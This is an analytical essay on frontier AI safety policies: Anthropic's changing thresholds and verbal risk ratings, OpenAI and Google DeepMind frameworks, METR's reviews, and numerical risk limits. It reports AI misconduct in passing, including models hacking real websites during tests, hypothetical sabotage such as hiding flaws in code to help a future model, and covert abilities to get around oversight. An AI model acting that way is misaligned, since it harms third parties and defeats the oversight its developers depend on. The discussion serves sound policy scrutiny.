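Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. At first an AI Safety Level described both a kind of model and the safeguards it needed. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

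In October 2024 Anthropic separated models from safeguards, much as biologists do. It now used "ASL" only for groups of safeguards, and a capability threshold determined which group a model needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (R&D):

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
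|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | Probably ASL-4, with details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals |
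| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

The numbering is confusing. A model that reached AI R&D-4 would need ASL-3 security, so someone told that a model was "at level 4" would have to ask which scale the speaker meant.

The content of a level can also change while its name stays the same. ASL-3 security originally covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders and everyone else working under a state's influence. Later that month it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that if a model helps novices make weapons, the main danger is that many people get access to it without safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. This seems reasonable, but nobody could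 tell from the name "ASL-3" that the standard now covered less.

### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the biological threshold. It did not claim that the model had. Version 2.2 of its policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

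This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense if an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missing one. As with Taggart and Wilke's weather warnings, the harm from each kind of error determines how likely the dangerous ability must be before the company should act. A company that says "cannot rule out" can then mean that the chance is above that threshold, without claiming to know whether it is 10% or 90%.

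Anthropic's test was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances, but Anthropic didn't say what probability that meant. Under the IPCC's definition, a model with a 30% chance of reaching the threshold would count as unlikely to reach it and wouldn't need ASL-3. An evaluator who wanted to be 99% sure that a model wouldn't reach the threshold would apply ASL-3 to many more models, and could also say they were following the policy.

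The phrase "cannot rule out" also becomes less informative as models improve. A company that can't rule out that one model has crossed a threshold probably can't rule it out for the next, more capable one. It could use the phrase for five models in a row while the chance of having crossed the threshold rose from 5% to 95%, much as asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at level 3 on the Torino scale while its impact probability tripled.

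### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. It dropped the "Low" and "Medium" levels from an earlier version because they had played no part in its safety work. The US government, by contrast, kept the green and blue levels of its terrorism alert system even though it never used them.

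OpenAI has also acted on abilities it couldn't confirm. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

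OpenAI went from saying what it didn't know in August to classifying what the model could do in September. This was more informative than a single color, because readers could see the company's judgment become firmer. But "Critical" may have misled people who took it to mean that the model was too dangerous to release. The level determined which protections OpenAI needed, and the company judged that it had them. It began releasing Astra within days, though Axios reported that it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

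### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes additional measures. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. This handles uncertain tests differently from "cannot rule out", because evaluators can check whether a model has reached an alert threshold without settling whether it could help someone build a weapon. It is difficult to decide how far below the critical level to set the alert.

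Some levels in the laboratory's September 2025 framework depend on whether a model's help would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Estimating expected harm requires at least a rough idea of how likely people are to misuse the model, so applying these levels involves a judgment about probability, though the framework gives no number for it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that society benefits only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

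### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In the February 2026 post explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened, partly because preset levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Biology was the company's main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

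Some of the ambiguity comes from the threshold's wording. If a model raises novices' chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure from 10% to 25%, it is unclear whether it has "significantly" helped them. A company could remove this ambiguity by choosing a number in advance, as some proposals for numerical limits would require, but the measurement would still be uncertain. In a trial with 40 novices, half of them using the model, five people might succeed with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference and seven people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favor about one time in five.

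The thresholds for AI research had the same problem. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### From lists of controls to strong arguments

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company now considered lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", so for each threshold the new policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For a model that could help novices make biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

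The threshold is still about ability, but the developer now has to say how much the likelihood of harm changes, again without a number for "significantly". The company also introduced regular Risk Reports, in which it rates risks in words such as "very low".

Anthropic still uses the term "ASL" for the protections on its existing models, especially ASL-3, but no longer for what future models will need. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this usage. When the company stopped defining future levels, its models had already reached ASL-3 and it had not specified ASL-4 in any detail.

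Anthropic acknowledges that the new approach has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It is also harder to catch a company breaking such a rule. Anthropic's first policy had exact requirements, and in October 2024 the company listed the ones it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy required between the models tested and the danger level.

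Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right about the three days. It then extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind. Dropping the margin was more honest than continuing to promise it. But outsiders can't measure how far a "strong argument" falls short the way they can measure a three-day delay.

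### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has also reworded its thresholds several times as its models improved. The one for AI research changed most:

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (first of two levels) | The model could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work |
| February 2026 | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
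| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

The company gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of such progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

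The July wording also settles a case that the February wording had left open. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It argues that a constant pace gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. The company admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

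The timing in February looks bad, because Anthropic found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out and then removed it from the policy within two weeks. But the rewording alone doesn't show whether the company was avoiding its own rule. A company that was trying to be honest might do the same, since people often discover that a definition is vague only when they have to apply it to a borderline case. A better test is whether the new version requires less of the company.

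AI R&D-4 required a written case about the risks of a model with the wrong goals. The 2026 policy has a separate threshold for this, which applies once it is plausible that a widely used model could commit serious sabotage. This threshold is probably easier to reach than one based on automating a researcher's job.

In February 2026 the higher biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May the company changed it to cover models that could replace scarce human experts in developing a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Replacing an expert is harder than helping a team, but the weapon no longer has to be as destructive. The new version also compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, which is useful because each new model could otherwise look like a small step beyond the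 last one.

The safeguards required at that threshold did become weaker. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model which substantially helped state weapons programs would require ASL-4 protection. Under its 2026 policy, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry protect such models against well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to do so on its own.

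### The dropped pledge

Version 2.2 opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0 the company commits to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety.

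If one careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. A pledge to wait would probably matter most in this situation, but Anthropic thinks waiting would do the least good here. The company argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other situations. It now adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken that promise.

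In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He thinks everything depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the policy at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, he asks how much the company had benefited from people who believed its old promises, which he thinks many relied on when making important decisions.

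In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the change. He worked with the AI evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic. He wants companies to treat their policies as works in progress instead of "sacred cows", and he thinks specific commitments were a mistake. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

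The best defense of Anthropic's decision to withdraw its old promise is that the promise may have been impossible to keep. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could instead have kept its levels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. Few outsiders would have noticed that the labels had come to mean less, but withdrawing the promise openly was more honest.

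This doesn't answer the complaint about the past, though. A pledge to pause is partly a forecast of what a company will do when pausing would set it back. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before that situation arose, so people had been relying on a forecast that the company no longer believed. In 2023, "We will pause if we can do so without falling behind" would have impressed far fewer people but been better calibrated.

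Anthropic has replaced some of its hard commitments with a public list of goals that it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find them. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by the deadline of January 1, 2027, and reported meeting the goal on October 6. This goal is easier to check than a capability threshold because someone could have shown that the company had missed it. But it concerns the company's effort on safety, and a company could meet every such goal while the risk from its models grew.

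### A threshold reached in a stock market filing

Anthropic discussed its AI research threshold in November 2026, in documents for its stock market listing. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's coverage, the company warned in the November 2 version that it might be approaching the threshold, and wrote in the November 10 version that people should consider it already reached.

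Playtech said the change did not necessarily reflect a recent technical breakthrough. The company had reassessed the risks of future models and thought that progress could speed up considerably with the next generations. The July wording allowed this because it counts a doubling that the company "observes or expects". The threshold had become partly a forecast, but with no stated probability, so a company could say it expected a doubling whether it thought the chance was 55% or 95%.

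The company also had a commercial reason not to alarm customers and regulators, but its lawyers had a reason to declare the threshold reached early, because investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* mentions an independent report in which METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. This supports part of the claim, though research can speed up without the pace of progress doubling.

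On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to slow it down and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits.

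Defenders of the new policy can point out that Anthropic accepted costly delays that no rule required. Critics can reply that the company chose when to slow down and for how long, and can end the pause when it likes. Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive and not a response to any particular safety risk, so outsiders can't tell whether the declaration 20 days earlier that the threshold had been reached made any difference.

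## Verbal ratings of AI risk and their outside reviews

A company that knows its model has crossed a capability threshold still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic rates this likelihood in its Risk Reports with words such as "very low" and "low", and the evaluation group METR publishes reviews of these ratings.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic tried out the approach in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers would reject, acts on its own and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has rated this kind of danger repeatedly since, under slightly different names:

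| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
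| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, for models as of July 15 | Low |

In April Anthropic acknowledged that the risk had grown, but the rating stayed at "very low". Outsiders couldn't tell whether the increase was trivial or had brought the risk almost to "low".

In June, Anthropic published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its summary put their alignment risk at "low", but a later section put it at "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25, then raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

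That change had little to do with the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, still described Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". The August report, published three weeks later, covered Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these included three cases of Anthropic's models hacking real websites during tests. Anthropic found them only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

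Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report also retroactively raised its rating of a February risk from "very low" to "low", in the section on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the likely reason. So people can discover that a verbal rating was too low without waiting for a catastrophe, if they learn that a safeguard it relied on wasn't working. Homeland security officials never corrected a past color in this way.

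### What the words mean

The 2025 summary gives no number or range for "very low". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models do not pose a "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. This replaces "very low" with "significant", which is also undefined. Mowshowitz doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions, and says this makes the overall conclusion "kind of vibey".

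Anthropic has said more about what evidence could change a rating. Its April report on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment. But the August change came from cybersecurity incidents, and Mowshowitz points out that the report's argument about misalignment doesn't directly cover them.

Anthropic was more specific about automated R&D, the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up uncontrollably. One of its tests, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Readers can track progress toward 85%, but they have no comparable number for misalignment.

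The August change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret because it could mean either a higher probability or less confidence. Anthropic later explained that the new rating "reflects our increased uncertainty". In the report, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to be cautious.

Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating. Suppose analysts were sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 0.05%, then realized there was a one in ten possibility that their argument was badly wrong and the chance was really 5%. Their overall probability would rise about tenfold, to 0.5%, even though their best guess was still 0.05%. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the rating rose for this reason or because the analysts came to think sabotage was more likely. Under the IPCC's scheme, Anthropic could have kept "very low" and reduced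 its stated confidence.

### How Anthropic builds the August rating

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behavior after its safeguards have prevented what they can. It then divides misalignment into three kinds:

- **Known:** Anthropic has reason to think it exists, usually because staff have seen examples.
- **Unknown and pervasive:** Nobody has detected it, but it would affect the model's behavior in a broad range of situations and could contribute to a catastrophe.
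- **Unknown and context-dependent:** It could also contribute to a catastrophe, but appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of the harm that the company would fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in this formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
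|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | Existence is "very unlikely", harm has no rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low", with less confidence | "Likely" |

"Expected harm" already combines the chance of harm and its severity, so two of the rows need only one more multiplication. Anthropic concludes that the total is "very low", then raises it to "low" for caution.

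Ranks can't be multiplied, so the calculation needs numbers. Here are two possible readings of the words, as illustrations rather than Anthropic's figures. Both treat expected harm as the chance of one catastrophe and assume that pervasive misalignment would cause that catastrophe unless Anthropic prevented it.

| Phrase | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" expected harm | 0.1% | 3% |
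| "Very unlikely" to exist | 0.1% | 5% |
| "Likely" to be prevented | 95% | 70% |
| "Somewhat likely" to be prevented | 75% | 55% |

The products are as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% | 3% × 30% = 0.9% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.1% × 25% = 0.025% | 5% × 45% = 2.25% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% | 3% × 30% = 0.9% |
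| Total | 0.035% | 4.05% |

The same words could therefore mean a risk of about 0.034% or about 4%. If only one in ten cases of pervasive misalignment would lead to a catastrophe, the totals fall to about 0.013% and 2%, and the ratio between them grows.

Anthropic's staff probably mean something closer to the strict reading, but the loose one isn't absurd. Both are within the IPCC's ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely", and The Lancet's "low" covered estimates of up to 3%. Many readers would take "very unlikely" to mean much more than 5%.

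### Where the argument is weakest

Mowshowitz objects to the "somewhat likely" rating in the table. He argues that if a model had a pervasive problem that nobody had noticed, the company probably wouldn't have done anything to prevent the harm. Anthropic might reply that some safeguards work even when nobody knows about the problem. But if the chance of prevention were 10% instead of 75%, the strict total would nearly triple, to 0.1%.

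Anthropic's analysis also excludes misalignment that someone deliberately causes, for example by tampering with training data. The company calls this risk "low" and considers it reasonable to leave out. On the strict reading, "low" is 0.1%, about three times the 0.035% risk that the company analyzed in detail. Mowshowitz argued similarly, without numbers, that the total risk can't be "very low" if one part of it is "low", so Anthropic's own claims already implied the higher rating.

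The most important claim in the argument is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. For example, it infers that severe misalignment is rare partly because nobody has observed it, and that inference would be worthless if a model could hide its behavior.

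Suppose "unlikely" meant a 5% chance that models have these abilities, and that the chance of a catastrophe would be 2% if they did. The combined probability would be 0.1%, again about three times the strict total. Multiplying several small probabilities is reassuring only if one mistake can't make all of them too small.

The August report's argument about automated R&D is less sensitive to the choice of words. Anthropic writes that its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" that automating research would have catastrophic effects, but they agree that current models can't replace the company's researchers. If there were only a 0.1% chance that they were wrong about the models, the risk from full automation would be at most 0.1%, whether automation would lead to disaster 5% of the time or 90%. Experts who disagree widely about the likelihood of disaster can therefore honestly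 call the risk "low". But this works only if the danger begins with full automation, and METR has disputed that it does.

### Which parts METR accepted

METR has agreed with Anthropic's rating in every review so far, though it has criticized the reasoning each time:

| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Doubted some arguments and evidence |
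| March 2026, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Agreed | Found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, by Mowshowitz's summary | Questioned the method |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Low | Agreed | Thought models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |

The verdict in the first row is from Bowman and colleagues, who say that METR and an internal review team both endorsed the level of risk. Bowman and colleagues agreed with most of the reviewers' criticisms and decided to publish without waiting for a consensus.

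In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It thought that several of Anthropic's claims needed more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident in the "very low" rating if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it wrote the February 11 version that METR reviewed. Weeks without major incidents are also weaker evidence against sabotage than against ordinary accidents, because a model that hid a flaw in code to help a future model wouldn't necessarily cause a visible incident that soon.

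METR's harshest review concerned automated R&D in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR concluded that the company's evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

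If a company asked 15 employees whether a model could do their jobs and all of them said no, up to about 18% of a large staff could still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a sample of 15, one answer is about 7% of the total.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. If it can, showing that a model can't replace researchers is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

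METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assesses a version with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and still concludes that the company's case was inadequate.

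Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument behind the August change in the risk rating from "very low" to "low". They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

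For automated R&D, METR had much better access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due largely to automation. In August, Anthropic thought the speedup was still below that threshold.

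METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes some disagreement and uncertainty within METR about this. Five days later, Anthropic told investors to treat the threshold as reached. The timing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind, but outsiders could see that an independent group had reached a similar view first.

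### What a reviewer can check

In the November review, METR could dispute whether the pace of progress had doubled because Anthropic can't adjust the meaning of "doubled" afterwards, but it could hardly dispute a rating of "low" in the same way. A METR researcher who thought the chance of a catastrophe was 0.01% and an Anthropic employee who thought it was 1% could both agree that the risk was "very low", so five agreements in five reviews are weaker evidence than they seem.

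Disagreement about verbal ratings is just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", yet he considers near-term catastrophes "clearly still unlikely". He may think the risk is greater than Anthropic does, or he may use "medium" for a probability that Anthropic would call "low".

Reviewers can still check a great deal when the rating is a word. They can count survey answers, look for missing steps, notice when one part of a risk is rated higher than the whole, and ask whether a new model deserves a worse rating than the last one. But they can't show that "very low" should have been "low" unless the raters define the boundary between the two. A reviewer could ask Anthropic's staff what odds they have in mind, as the State Department official asked Sherman Kent, and publish the range of answers.

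The published criticism partly makes up for the vague ratings. Readers of METR's May review learn that "very low" was poorly supported when Anthropic published it, which they could not have learned from the rating alone. But readers who hear only that METR agreed would miss this.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. According to Scripps News, the redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the speedup. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

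The reviews also arrive late. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. By the time METR found the evidence for February's rating inadequate, in May, Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than the one under review.

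## Attempts to put numbers on AI risk thresholds

METR could hardly dispute Anthropic's rating of "low" because the company had never said how much risk "low" allows. Regulators in other industries often set numerical limits. The US aviation authority wants a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to have at most a one in a billion chance of happening per flight-hour. British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and "broadly acceptable" if that chance is below 1 in a million.

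Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and propose similar ones for AI. They want companies, and ideally governments, to set the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given size, then use it to work out which model abilities call for extra protection.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Their method has three steps:

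1. Set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may add to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack.
2. Build a risk model, a map of the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the ability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That ability becomes the capability threshold.

The last step needs estimates of how much each ability raises the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, collected some for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting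 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get around safeguards, and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

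Suppose a government decided that AI may add at most 0.2 percentage points to this chance. An AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 points without the safeguards in the last row and 0.1 points with them. That ability would become a capability threshold, and any AI that reached it would need those safeguards. If the limit were 0.05 points, the safeguards would not be enough.

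The calculation uses a median, which hides how widely the estimates vary. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 forecasters whose median estimate for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If AI multiplied everyone's estimate by five, as the virology test did for the median expert, someone at 0.005% would think it added 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the limit. Someone at 1% would think it added 4 points, twenty times the limit. They would disagree about whether the ability needed a threshold.

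Another weakness of the conditional forecasts is that they don't match a later survey. Most of the 2025 participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert's forecast implied that the risk for 2028 would then be about 1.5%, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions. Passing the test may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once a model had done it.

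### Why the estimates should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues did not recommend letting risk estimates decide whether a company may release a model. Incidents are few, so forecasters have to rely on risk models and judgment. Nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points.

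They also expected companies to abuse the method, because a company that may proceed only if its estimate is below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. A calculation would give that estimate an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggested bringing in outside assessors, or having each assessor judge only one step of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a particular total.

For now, they recommend that risk thresholds help set capability thresholds, and that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A risk estimate above the limit could still require the company, for example, to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

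Choosing the limit is a value judgment, and regulators have set very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion for some Swiss installations. Stating the limits as numbers makes this disagreement visible, while calling both risks "acceptable" would hide it.

A risk limit also needs a rule about what it covers. The US once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If it had instead divided the dangers into ten categories and kept the limit of 30 for each, it would have allowed a total of 300 in a million. A company could similarly raise the total risk it is allowed by applying a limit to each model separately and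 releasing more models.

The choice of comparison can matter just as much. If three competitors already sell models that help attackers, a fourth company can argue that its own model adds almost no risk, and each of the other three can argue the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### What developers have written down

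By the end of 2025, developers had mostly not adopted numerical risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each, with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

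Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk.

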